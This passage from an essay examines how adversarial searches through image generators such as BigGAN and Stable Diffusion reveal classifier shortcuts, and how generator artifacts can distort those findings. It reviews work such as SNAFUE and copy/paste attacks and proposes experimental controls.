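# Classifier shortcut or generator artifact: what attacks run through image generators reveal

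## What an attack through an image generator finds, and what it leaves open

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "traffic light", usually with a score for every label on the list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, trained by adjusting their internal numbers until their labels match most of those given in a large set of labelled photographs. Nobody specifies which features of a photograph should count, so researchers have to find out by experiment which ones do. One kind of experiment uses a neural network that generates images to search for pictures that the classifier mislabels. These pictures often suggest a reason for the error, for instance that a particular object or background pushes the classifier towards a wrong label. But the image generator produced all of these pictures, and it has biases too.

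The target classifier is the network under attack, whose learned associations are under study. The generator is the network that produces the images.

### Shortcuts

Training finds a rule that fits the photographs, but not necessarily the rule that people had in mind. Most photographs of cows show grass, for example, so a rule that responds to grass gets most of them right. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that recognition software correctly labelled cows in alpine pastures but missed or badly labelled cows on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. The word also refers to a feature, such as grass for "cow", that a classifier uses because it went with the class in training, though it does not define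 the class.

Ordinary testing rarely exposes shortcuts, because the test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs, so the cows stand on grass in both. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem. They trained a network to tell stars from moons using images in which each shape always appeared in the same two corners. The network learned the corners, so it scored well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the shapes moved. To expose shortcuts, researchers therefore need images unlike the usual test set, and a generator can supply them in any quantity.

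### Two kinds of generator

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the first kind, the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which estimates whether an image came from the training photographs or from the generator. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's estimates and changing the generator to raise the discriminator's error. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police.

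A diffusion model learns from photographs to which its makers have added random noise in steps. It generates images by reversing that process, starting from noise and removing a little at a time until a picture is left (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026, *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*). In text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, a written prompt guides the removal.

GANs and diffusion models both build an image from internal numbers, called the latent, that a researcher can alter. In a GAN, the latent is the list of random numbers at the input or the values in a middle layer. In a diffusion model, it can be the starting noise or the numbers that encode the prompt.

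### Why the search goes through a generator

The older way to attack a classifier is to start from a photograph and change every pixel very slightly until the label flips. This works reliably, but to a person the change looks like random or faintly textured noise. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) observe in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* that such attacks hardly ever yield an insight into the network that a human can put into words. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) had the same problem in *Spurious Features Everywhere* when they wanted to adjust the pixels of a plain grey image until it showed what a classifier looks for. They had to use a classifier trained to resist pixel attacks, because an ordinary one would have produced only meaningless noise.

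An attack through an image generator tends to make changes a person can name because the generator restricts the search. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and almost every combination of them is a pattern that no photograph contains and no word describes. A search that can change each number separately ends up with one of these patterns. If the search can change only the latent, every change passes through a generator trained to make pictures that look like photographs, so the result tends to be something a person can name, such as a colour, a texture or an extra object. An attack that changes visible, describable features is called a feature-level attack. In Casper and colleagues' opening example, coloured circles in a generated patch led them to try a real traffic light, which changed the label of a bee photograph to "fly".

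In its simplest form the search is one formula:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; f_t\big(g(z+\delta)\big)$$

Here z is the starting latent, δ is the change to it, g is the generator, and f_t is the target classifier's score for a wrong label t. The formula picks the δ that maximizes this score on the generator's output. In practice, a computer works towards this δ in small steps. At each step, it generates the image for the current latent, computes the score for t, and calculates how a small change in each latent number would alter that score, working backwards through the classifier to the pixels and then through the generator to the latent. It then moves the latent slightly in the direction that raises the score.

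*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) minimizes the negative logarithm of the same score, which is equivalent to maximizing the score, and adds two constraints. One keeps the latent near a random starting point, since the search might otherwise arrive at the same picture every time. The other uses a second classifier, separate from the target, to keep the picture recognizable as what it should show. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion and searches over the words of the prompt. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) does not use the backward calculation. It generates images in bulk, keeps the ones that the target classifier mislabels, and looks for a description that produces more of them.

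All of these evaluate f on the output of g, so both networks shape every result. Carnemolla and colleagues write that their method derives its insights "solely from the classifier's internal representations". That is fair in the sense that the method needs no training photographs, but Stable Diffusion drew the images and a language model proposed the words for the prompts. Carnemolla and colleagues did test for bias from these sources by starting some searches from a misleading word, such as "lion" when the class was "tiger", and the searches recovered features of the right class. The test shows that a misleading starting word does little harm, but it is weaker evidence about bias in Stable Diffusion itself, which would be present whatever the starting word.

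### Three claims inside one association

A result from Wiles and colleagues shows what people conclude from such searches. They asked the text-to-image model Imagen for "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and passed the images to a ResNet-50, a standard classifier design, which they had in a version trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. It labelled 0.0014% of the flies "bee". With the words "it is on a flower" added to the prompt, the figure rose to 0.72%, about 500 times as high. The natural summary is that the classifier associates flowers with bees. That sentence contains three claims:

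- The output claim: the classifier gives the answer "bee" to these images, this often.
- The feature claim: the flower causes the answer, and not some other detail of the images.
- The natural-image claim: the same happens with real photographs, so that the classifier takes a real fly for a bee more often when it sits on a flower.

The label a classifier gives an image is a fact about the classifier, wherever the image came from, and anyone can check it by feeding the image in again. This is enough for an attacker who only wants an image that gets past the classifier, which is the setting where the method began. To call the label an error, somebody also has to confirm that the image shows what it should. Song and colleagues made 1,000 images of each handwritten digit, all of which the target classifier labelled as something other than the intended digit, and had five paid workers judge each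 one. In the run against the stronger of two defended classifiers, the workers accepted 88.8% of the images as the intended digit, but only 57.3% of the intended 1s. The same kind of vote agreed with the true label on 99.6% of ordinary digits, so careless workers can't explain the gap. For the other 42.7% of the 1s, there is no evidence that the classifier was wrong.

Generators can undermine the feature claim because a change to the latent or the prompt seldom alters just one thing. Casper and colleagues ask whether their own images fool the network through qualities people can name or through "hidden motifs", details that people overlook in a generated image and that drive the classifier's answer in place of the feature they name. In the fly experiment, the caption that first described the errors mentioned a blurred background and a green one as well as a flower. Wiles and colleagues tested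 each sentence of the caption separately alongside the plain prompt, which singled out the flower among the things the caption names. This test cannot rule out details that Imagen draws along with a flower but no caption mentions, such as a different angle or a plumper insect.

Sometimes the feature named in the prompt appears on the wrong object. Fathi and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2 a picture of a table and a round clock with the prompt "a square table and another object". Squared forms appeared on the clock, while the table changed little. A researcher who relied on the prompt would wrongly attribute the effect of the squared clock to a square table.

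Two scores from Carnemolla and colleagues are ambiguous in the same way. Images generated from the prompt "A picture of a balance beam" scored 0 out of 100 for that class, and adding phrases about athletic attire, indoor training and the like raised the score to 27. The classifier may recognize a balance beam only when the image also shows athletes, which would be a shortcut. Or Stable Diffusion may draw something other than gymnastic equipment unless the prompt mentions athletes.

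The natural-image claim depends on how well the generator's pictures stand in for photographs. Song and colleagues describe an ideal generator that can produce every legitimate image of every class and nothing else, but no real generator does that. Wiles and colleagues say they have no access to the true distribution of images and use Imagen to approximate it, so the 500-fold increase was measured on Imagen's flies. If Imagen gave flies on flowers the furry bodies of bees, the increase would appear even with a classifier that made no such mistake on photographs. Wiles and colleagues also looked for similar failures in real images from a web search and found them, which makes their case stronger than most.

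A generator artifact is an apparent association that exists, or is described as it is, because of the generator and not because of how the classifier treats natural images. Flies with bee-like bodies would create an association that does not hold in photographs. With the square clock, the effect would be real but wrongly named.

### What the search never finds

The attack also can't find a shortcut involving something the generator g never draws, however strongly the classifier relies on it, because the formula takes a maximum over only the images that g can draw. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their attack as limited by the efficiency and quality of the generator.

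The search used by Carnemolla and colleagues picks words from one language model's vocabulary and translates them into the vocabulary of the text encoder that feeds Stable Diffusion. The two vocabularies overlap only in part, and the search learns to avoid words without a counterpart. A safety filter also discards images it flags as unsuitable. The search would probably miss a shortcut that depends on one of these words or images, or describe it indirectly. Finding no shortcuts is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has none. The search also doesn't rank the shortcuts it finds by their importance on real photographs.

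### Why the difference matters for repair

After a finding like the one about flies, someone who maintains a classifier has to decide whether to retrain it, change its data, or discard the finding. The right choice depends on which of the claims are true.

If all the classifiers tested rely on the feature, the fault probably lies in the training photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues describe finding the training images that contain the feature and removing them or giving them less weight, which takes a lot of manual labelling. They also propose SpuFix, which subtracts the feature's positive contribution from the class score and needs no retraining. All of these remedies depend on identifying the correct feature. If a hidden motif caused the error, rebalancing the flower photographs will not fix it.

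If the natural-image claim fails, there is no error on photographs to repair, and retraining can do damage. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SafeFix* that fine-tuning a model on images it got wrong can make it worse on images it got right, and that synthetic training images may differ from the original data and introduce new errors. For example, when asked for a sad, darker-skinned woman with red hair, standard diffusion models often return a darker-skinned man with black hair. Retraining a face classifier on such pictures, labeled with the requested description, would teach it the generator's mistake. When the natural-image claim fails, it is therefore reasonable to discard the finding, unless the classifier will have to handle generated or hostile images, in which case the output claim alone is a reason to act.

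The size of the effect also matters. Even at about 500 times the base rate, fewer than 1% of Imagen's images of flies on flowers were classified as bees, so a team could reasonably decide that fixing this can wait.

The harm from discarding a true finding is harder to see, because the usual test set won't reveal the shortcut. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder in about 15% of ImageNet's training photographs for "hummingbird", and part of one in another 15%. A classifier that has learned to use the feeder as a cue loses little or no accuracy on test photographs, where feeders and hummingbirds still appear together. Yet four ImageNet classifiers labeled real photographs of a feeder without a hummingbird as "hummingbird".

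## Attacks through a GAN, and the test of pasting in natural objects

The bee that the classifier labeled a "fly" beside a traffic light comes from an experiment in which Casper and colleagues used BigGAN, a GAN that generates images of the ImageNet classes, to attack a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Most earlier attacks through a generator had used small classifiers and simple datasets, such as handwritten digits or faces, while ImageNet has a thousand classes. The team also wanted each generated feature to be universal, meaning that it works in many photographs. A change that fools the classifier in a single photograph may exploit some accident of that photograph, in which case it shows little about what the classifier has learned in general.

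### Three ways to insert a generated feature

BigGAN starts with a coarse grid of numbers and refines it in stages into an image. The column of numbers at each grid position determines what the image shows around that spot. The attacks alter these numbers between two stages. Small additional changes to BigGAN's input made the attacks work better.

In a patch attack, BigGAN generates a small square image, and a program pastes it over one sixteenth of a natural photograph, leaving the rest unchanged.

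A region attack starts from a picture that BigGAN has already generated. The program picks a random square containing an eighth of the numbers in one of the intermediate grids, replaces those numbers and lets BigGAN finish the picture. The later stages blend the change into its surroundings, so the new feature can look like part of the scene.

A generalized patch is a piece cut out of an image changed by a region attack. The program compares the image before and after the attack, smooths the differences, and cuts out the 10% of pixels that changed most. The patch can have any shape, and the program can lay it over any other image.

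Patch attacks generally worked best and are the easiest to interpret, because only the patch can contain BigGAN's peculiarities. In a region attack, the animal, the background and the lighting all come from BigGAN, and any of them might contribute to the classifier's mistake. Casper and colleagues also tried a fourth type, which alters a quarter of the numbers at every position. It mainly changed textures and was hard to make universal, so they limited it to one class of generated picture at a time.

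### What the search rewards

The search looks for the change δ to BigGAN's numbers that minimizes this loss:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y\big)+L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

x is a source image, t is a random distortion such as a blur or a rotation, and l is the patch's location. A is the whole procedure that turns these into a finished image, C is the target classifier, and y is the wrong class the attacker wants. E is the average over many random choices of x, t and l. The cross-entropy, L with the subscript "x-ent", is the negative logarithm of the classifier's score for y. So the first part is the simple search for a high score on a wrong class, averaged over those choices.

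The second part penalizes images for how they look. In the basic version it contains only the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle. With only this penalty, the search has an easy way out, since it can draw the target class itself. A patch that shows a fly may well make the classifier answer "fly", but that is hardly a discovery. Casper and colleagues therefore added three "disguise" terms:

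$$L_{\text{reg}}(a)=\lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(a)+\lambda_2\,\ell_D(p)+\lambda_3\,H(q)-\lambda_4\,\ell_y(q)$$

TV is the total variation, p is the patch, cut out of the attack image a and resized, and the λs are weights that the researchers set. D is BigGAN's discriminator, and its term is small when D scores the patch as a photograph. C′ is an auxiliary classifier that helps to steer the generator, and q is the list of scores it gives to p. H is the entropy of those scores, which is small when nearly all the score goes to one class, so this term favours patches that look like one definite thing. The last term is the cross-entropy for the target class y, this time with a minus sign, so the loss rises when C′ gives that class a higher score. Training determines what the patch looks like instead.

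For C′, Casper and colleagues used two ResNet50s trained to resist pixel attacks, because these made the results easier to interpret. Five networks therefore shape a disguised patch:

| Network | Its job | What it can add to the finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BigGAN's generator | Draws the feature | Limits the feature to what BigGAN can draw |
| BigGAN's discriminator | Scores how much the patch looks like a photograph | A standard of realism learned against this one generator |
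| Two auxiliary ResNet50s | Push the patch towards a definite class and away from the target class | Much of what the patch seems to show |
| Target ResNet50 | Scores the wrong class | The association under study |

Only the last row concerns the question the attack is meant to answer. A disguised patch may look like a crane partly because an auxiliary classifier rewarded it for resembling some specific thing. The crane is then weak evidence of what the target classifier associates with the wrong class.

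Casper and colleagues describe such a patch. Its target class was "pufferfish", but at full size it clearly showed a crane, and the target classifier labelled it as one. It also had some of a pufferfish's patterning and colours. They suggest that when the program shrinks the patch and pastes it into a photograph, the crane's fine details fade and the pufferfish pattern becomes more prominent. Someone who looked only at the enlarged patch would conclude that cranes make the classifier predict "pufferfish". They also warn that people find traces of the target class much more easily once they know what it is, so the disguise may seem less convincing to readers who already know the class.

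### What changed without the generator

To learn what each part contributes, Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the patch attack:

- the full method
- the full method without the generator, so that the search changes pixels directly
- the full method without the discriminator term
- the full method without the entropy term
- the full method without the term against the target class
- the generator alone, with no disguise terms
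- neither the generator nor the disguise terms, which amounts to a pixel-level patch attack from 2017

For each version, they picked target classes at random and trained patches until 250 passed a disguise test, meaning that the target classifier did not assign the patch to the target class when shown the patch alone. They then pasted each patch into 100 photographs and averaged the classifier's confidence in the target class.

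The 2017 method did worst of the seven at fooling the classifier and had the third-lowest rate of successful disguise. It differs from the generator-only version only in searching over pixels directly instead of through BigGAN, so these two make the cleanest comparison. BigGAN's patches fooled the classifier better, even though a pixel search could in principle produce any picture that BigGAN can. A likely reason is that BigGAN steers the search towards large, coherent shapes, which survive blurring and rotation, while a pixel search gets stuck in fine patterns. The pixel patches did contain more fine patterns and fewer coherent objects. So the generator makes it easier to see what the classifier responds to, but it also affects which patterns the search finds and how well they work.

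To keep the comparison fair, Casper and colleagues started every patch from a BigGAN picture, including those made by the pixel methods. Traces of the starting picture survived in some of the finished pixel patches, which kept a "veneer-like resemblance" to things other than the target class. This makes sense because each step of the search mostly changes what affects the loss, so other parts of the starting picture can remain. A viewer could easily mistake the leftover object for the cause of the error. The same can happen when the search runs through the generator, since it also has to start from some picture. One way to check is to start from several unrelated pictures and trust only the features that keep appearing.

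Two baselines used real photographs. Resized photographs of the target class, pasted in as patches, gave a mean confidence in that class of 0.0024, and cut-outs from the centre of such photographs gave 0.0018. An even split among a thousand classes would give 0.001. The comparison with generated patches is uneven because the search tuned every generated patch over many steps, while nobody tuned or selected the photographs. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that real pictures affect the classifier less than generated ones.

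The patches also work when printed and photographed. Casper and colleagues made 100 more disguised patches, printed the best 10, and photographed each next to nine objects, including a banana, a toaster and a pair of sunglasses. The mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318, so the patches lost less than half of their effect. Some patches trained against a group of other classifiers also worked on a ResNet50 not used in their training. Many failed, but a sizable fraction raised its mean confidence in the target class above 0.1. A pattern that still works after being printed and photographed can't depend on exact pixel values, but it can still be something that people see and overlook, like the colouring of the pufferfish.

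### From coloured circles to a traffic light

None of this shows whether the feature that people name is the one that fools the classifier. Casper and colleagues tested that with copy/paste attacks, in which a person pastes one natural image into another to cause a chosen misclassification. They picked a source class and a target class, such as bee and fly, and generated universal features for that pair using the basic attacks without the disguise terms. They then looked through these features for motifs that resemble natural objects, pasted photographs of such objects into photographs of the source class, and ran the classifier.

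A photograph of a traffic light has coloured circles but none of the fine detail that BigGAN put into its patches. If the coloured circles cause the patches' effect, pasting in the traffic light should have a similar effect. If a motif hidden in the fine detail causes it, the traffic light should have no effect unless it happens to contain the same motif. A successful test is therefore evidence for the visible feature, while a failed test is weaker evidence against it, because the photograph may be a poor example of the feature.

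In the opening example, the pasted traffic light changed the classifier's answer from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence. BigGAN did not draw any part of the picture, so the change reflects how this classifier responds to this image rather than a quirk of BigGAN's drawing.

It is much less clear how far the result generalizes. The classifier gave the original photograph only 55% for "bee", so it was already a borderline case. For most of the pairs, Casper and colleagues allowed themselves 10 attempts at finding a natural patch. They then showed the 6 source photographs, out of 50, in which the patch had raised the target class the most, and gave the mean confidence before and after for those 6. The best 6 of 50 will show a rise even if the patch does nothing on average. The 10 attempts add more selection. If an irrelevant object had a 1 in 20 chance (an invented figure)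 of producing a convincing set of six, the chance that at least one of ten such objects would do so is about 40%. The jump to 97% is too large to dismiss as noise, but the published examples show only that such images exist, not how often adding a traffic light makes the classifier mistake a bee for a fly.

Casper and colleagues also generated pictures that maximize the classifier's score for "fly" without using BigGAN or bee photographs, and found little sign of traffic lights in them. They think this is because their attack looks for what turns a bee into a fly, while these pictures only show what is typical of flies. That is plausible, since a feature may matter only when a bee is present. However, the absence of BigGAN could also explain the difference, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. The pixel patch for the same bee-to-fly attack did use bee photographs, and it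 showed no coherent objects either. So BigGAN probably made the coloured circles recognizable to a person, and the pasted photograph was then needed to test whether they meant anything to the classifier.

One of the four attacks, which aimed to turn traffic lights into flies, failed. Casper and colleagues said at the time that they did not claim these examples were necessarily adversarial, and a follow-up paper, *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), counts them as unsuccessful.

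### Controls for a pasted-object test

A pasted object adds a feature, hides part of the picture, and creates an odd image with a rectangle in it. The first control is therefore to paste random objects of the same size in the same places. If a teapot changes the label from bee to fly as often as a traffic light does, the coloured circles don't explain the change. The random objects should also get ten attempts, with the best one counting, because the traffic light did.

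In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier studies of pasted text ignored the covering problem. Their own evaluation is meant to separate the effect of the pasted item from the loss of whatever it covers. Casper and colleagues addressed a related problem in another experiment, where they retrained classifiers on attacked images. They put patches on half of the images in both classes, so that the presence of a patch did not reveal the class.

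The second control is to report results for all 50 photographs instead of the best 6, and to choose the object on one set of photographs and measure its effect on another. The average effect over all 50 could be small, which would not disprove the association but would matter to anyone deciding whether to repair it.

The third is to count the other wrong answers. Bees and flies look alike, so a classifier that fails to recognize the bee for any reason may well answer "fly". The claim that the traffic light points towards "fly" requires "fly" to gain more than "ant" or "beetle" does, or at least more than it gains from random objects. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) reports a non-negligible number of cases in which a pasted word moved the answer to a class other than the one written. It counts every wrong answer as a success, which is sensible for studying safety, but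 finding out what a classifier associates with what requires knowing which wrong answer it gave.

It also helps to vary the object. A photograph of a traffic light contains coloured circles, a dark box and perhaps a pole against the sky. Testing plain coloured discs, or a traffic light with the lamps painted out, would show which of these matters. Casper and colleagues' hypothesis was about "colorful balls", and a traffic light is only one example.

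The last control uses the same scene without the suspected feature. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes ImageNet classifiers that ignore the one object clearly in view and name an absent class because of an added object. As a check, it also tests them on generated images of the right class with nothing added. They do about as well on these as on their usual images, so generated images don't confuse them in general.

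Such a control would also be useful where no generator is involved. *NatADiff* (2025) contains heat maps of where a ResNet50's score for the wrong class is most sensitive in real photographs that it misclassifies. In one, a school bus driving past snowbanks is classified as a snowplow. The heat map is strongest around the bus and the snow, which *NatADiff* takes to suggest that the classifier associates vehicles beside snowbanks with snowplows. But the size or colour of the bus might matter as much as the snow. Pasting the bus onto a dry road would help show how much the snow matters.

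### SNAFUE

The copy/paste tests of 2021 depended on a person who looked at generated patches, guessed what they showed, and went looking for photographs. In 2022, Casper and colleagues automated these steps with a method called SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a network represents an image internally. Here it comes from the layer of the target classifier just before the final scores. For one source class and one target class, SNAFUE works as follows:

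1. BigGAN draws 30 synthetic patches in the way described above, and the program keeps the 10 that fool the classifier best. An auxiliary classifier still keeps them from looking like the target class, but the terms that reward a realistic look are gone.
2. The program runs these 10 patches, and a large collection of small natural images, through the target classifier and records the embeddings.
3. It gives more weight to the synthetic patches that work best, and less weight to the numbers in the embedding that vary a lot from one synthetic patch to the next.
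4. It picks the 300 natural images whose embeddings are most similar to that of any synthetic patch. It leaves out every image for which the target class is among the classifier's ten most likely answers.
5. It pastes each of the 300 at random places into 50 photographs of the source class and keeps the 10 that raise the target class the most.

Casper and colleagues report a collection of 265,457 images, but the sources they list add up to 245,457. They define the success rate as the share of patched photographs that the classifier assigns to the target class, minus the same share without the patch. This improves on 2021 because it discounts photographs that the classifier would have got wrong anyway.

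They ran these experiments on a ResNet18, a smaller relative of the ResNet50 attacked in 2021. They first tried to reproduce the nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of, three of which were their own. SNAFUE found natural patches that succeeded in all nine cases, and in most cases their features were similar to those in the original work. This is decent evidence that the earlier findings were not just lucky picks.

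The largest experiment paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, as a source, with the five target classes that the classifier most often confuses with it. It tested 10 natural patches for each of these 5,000 attacks, and 3,451 of the 50,000 patches (6.9%) succeeded on at least half of the source photographs. For example, pasted cats made the classifier label envelopes "carton", and pasted young children made it label tandem bicycles "tricycle". The classifier also associated red or orange cars with fiddler crabs.

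For comparison, they took cut-outs from the centre of target-class photographs and screened them at the same rate, and 10.4% of these succeeded. It is impressive that pictures the classifier does not take for the target class succeeded about two thirds as often as pictures of the target class itself. The control also casts doubt on the baseline of 0.0024 from 2021. The two figures measure different things, but a good number of natural patches worked in the later experiment, where they were selected, the classes were easily confused, and the patches covered about 15% of the image instead of 6%.

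For all but one of the 5,000 class pairs, at least one natural patch fooled the classifier on at least one source photograph. This result is weaker than it sounds, because each pair had 500 chances (10 patches on each of 50 photographs) and the classes were the ones the classifier already confuses.

The method mostly failed with unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues tried to make the classifier mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten kinds of traffic-related object, since an error like this might lead a car to overlook a pedestrian. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. Casper and colleagues attribute this to a limitation of either SNAFUE or copy/paste attacks in general. It may be their most informative result about generator artifacts. If the synthetic patches worked because of features that people can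 name and that occur in photographs, more of the natural lookalikes should have worked too. For unrelated classes, the synthetic patches seem to rely instead on patterns that few photographs contain. Still, the collection may have lacked the right images, or the similarity search may have missed them.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted four shortcuts in a classifier and added the patches that trigger them to SNAFUE's collection. SNAFUE ranked the right patch in its top ten in only two of the four cases. Excluding images of the target class can also fail. In an attack meant to make the classifier label hippopotamuses as "Indian elephants", SNAFUE returned pictures of African elephants.

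### How much of the generator is left

SNAFUE measures its final result on photographs, for example by testing whether pasting in a cat makes the classifier mistake a photocopier for a printer, so the effect can't be an artifact of BigGAN. BigGAN also no longer directly determines how the feature is described, because the person at the end looks at natural images instead of generated ones. An error like mistaking the crane for a clue about pufferfish can't arise that way.

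But the search still depends on the generator, because the synthetic patches determine which 300 images, roughly 0.1% of the collection, get pasted into a photograph. If BigGAN never draws a feature, photographs of that feature probably go untested.

Casper and colleagues varied the number of synthetic patches from 4 to 64 and found that it hardly affected how well the final natural patches worked, whereas screening more natural images did help. They think the synthetic patches are redundant, which lets the method run with little compute but means the patches may not reveal every weakness between two classes. The redundancy might come from the classifier, if there is one dominant way to make it classify a bee as a fly, or from BigGAN, if it keeps generating the same few things. Running the search with a second generator would help distinguish these explanations.

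If I were repairing such a classifier, I would most want to run a version of SNAFUE without BigGAN, picking 300 photographs at random and keeping the best 10.

Neither SNAFUE paper reports how well random photographs do. If they did nearly as well, BigGAN would have little influence on the findings, but it would also be of little use. The test with 4 to 64 patches can't replace this comparison, because four redundant patches may direct the search as strongly as 64.

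Hidden motifs can also survive the selection, because SNAFUE compares embeddings, and two images may have similar embeddings for reasons that no person would see. This is not much of a worry when the ten photographs share an obvious subject, such as cats. But for an attack that turns a redbone into a vizsla, another breed of brown dog, SNAFUE returned photographs with brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and Casper and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered. The controls for a pasted traffic light would apply here too, testing one feature at a time.

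These results come from ResNets, a design published in 2016, and a generator from 2018, so the specific associations they found are mostly of historical interest. In the nearest recent counterpart, which uses no generator, Qraitem and colleagues attacked vision-language models, which link images to text and can sort pictures into classes that a user describes in words. They searched a large collection of captioned web images for logos, symbols and scraps of text, and removed any text that matched a class name. They then pasted each item at random places into images of all the other classes and ranked the items by how often the model switched to the target class. Brown logos caused switches to "Brown Hair", and red and white designs caused switches to "Japan". Items found with one model kept up to 90% of their effect on another.

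Their search uses no generator that could distort the result, and it tests each item on every sampled image from the other classes, whereas the 2021 examples showed the best six. But it can only find what is in the collection. Casper and colleagues list the same limitation for SNAFUE, and a generator avoids it only to the extent that it can draw things the collection lacks.

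## How an image generator can create or distort an apparent shortcut

A search through a fixed collection of photographs can miss a shortcut, but it returns only photographs. An image generator can also miss shortcuts, and it can draw the wrong object, change several features when a researcher wants to change one, or leave unnoticed traces in every picture. Researchers have measured all of these problems, though usually for purposes other than checking a claimed shortcut.

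### Pictures that do not show the class

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, look for kinds of image that a classifier gets wrong by writing the kind into the prompt, for example a red van in a forest. They name three ways in which the generator can fail to deliver it:

- An out-of-class image does not show the class. The forest contains a truck, say, or no vehicle at all.
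- An out-of-subgroup image shows the class without the requested details, such as a red sedan in place of the van.
- An out-of-distribution image is unlike real pictures of any kind, for instance a van that melts into a tree trunk.

When a generator is asked for a van, its failures can mislead in different ways. If it draws a truck and the classifier answers "truck", the classifier is correct. If it draws a sedan and the classifier answers "boat", the classifier has made a real mistake, but it would be wrong to blame the mistake on vans. If it draws a melted van, any answer from the classifier tells us little about how it handles photographs.

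The second kind is probably not rare. Metzen and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for cars in 100 combinations of colour, background and body type, then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to classify each picture by combination. CLIP's label matched the request for about 89% of the images. The other 11% include both out-of-subgroup images and CLIP's own mistakes, and the figure doesn't separate the two.

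Out-of-class images can be more common than that, at least with an older generator. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) generated images of ImageNet classes with BigGAN and kept only those that the classifier under test gave the intended label. Five human judges, who could search the web if they didn't know a class, then checked the remaining images. In an average run they judged 192 unaltered images, and a majority of them rejected 53, more than a quarter.

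The classifier had given the intended label to all 53 images that the judges rejected, so its agreement doesn't prove that an image shows the class. BigGAN and the classifiers both learned from ImageNet, and a texture or background that usually goes with a class may be enough for both. If so, a classifier that labels a picture "volcano" when it has no recognizable volcano may be using a shortcut. Some judges may also have been too strict about unfamiliar classes. The figure of 53 in 192 isn't BigGAN's overall error rate, because the judges never saw the images that the classifier had turned down, which probably included many more bad ones.

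The judges voted again after the attack altered an image, because the alteration can change what the image shows. Dunn and colleagues did not count the attack as a success if the judges decided that the image no longer showed its original class. Larger alterations changed the class more often.

### How a few bad pictures become many of the failures

Suppose a researcher generates images of a class and counts how often the classifier gives another label. Let e be the share of out-of-class images, p the classifier's failure rate on valid images, and q the rate at which it gives another label to out-of-class ones. Out of N images, N(1 − e) are valid and produce N(1 − e)p failures. The other Ne produce Neq. Dividing by N gives the observed failure rate:

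$$r = (1-e)\,p + e\,q$$

In an invented example, a generator produces 1,000 images, and 20 of them are out of class. Those 20 all count as failures, and the classifier also fails on 5% of the 980 valid images, or 49, so the researcher observes 69 failures. The observed failure rate of 6.9% is only modestly above the 5% rate on valid images. But out-of-class images make up 29% of the failures, compared with 2% of all the images, so anyone who looks for a pattern in the failures is partly describing the generator's mistakes.

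This problem gets worse as the classifier improves. If the classifier fails on 0.5% of valid images instead of 5%, the collection contains about 5 genuine failures and the same 20 bad pictures, so the generator accounts for 80% of it.

Dunn and colleagues' rejected images show that a classifier can give the intended label to a picture that people don't accept. When q is smaller than p, out-of-class images make the classifier look better than it is.

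Many claims about shortcuts rest on comparing failure rates between two prompts, where generator errors can have a larger effect. With q = 1, the formula becomes p + e(1 − p). If a longer prompt raises the share of out-of-class images from e₀ to e₁ and leaves p unchanged, the failure rate rises by (e₁ − e₀)(1 − p), which is nearly the full increase in out-of-class images when p is small. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, the classifier labelled 0.72% of the flies on flowers "bee". If Imagen had drawn a bee in that share of the pictures, and the classifier had labelled each of these correctly, the count would have been about the same. Similar failures among web images are a good reason to doubt that this explains the whole effect, but the 500-fold increase doesn't rule it out.

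Metzen and colleagues generate 16 images for each prompt and rank prompts by the classifier's median score for the right class, which a few out-of-class images barely change. They also increase the weight of the class word in the prompt by half, so that the object appears more reliably. Raising the weight further damaged the images. The median also ignores rare genuine failures, such as an error on 0.72% of images, and it stops helping when most of the images for a prompt are out of class. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may then report an error the classifier didn't make, and that there is no reliable way to notice this without something like a human check.

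### Edits that change several things at once

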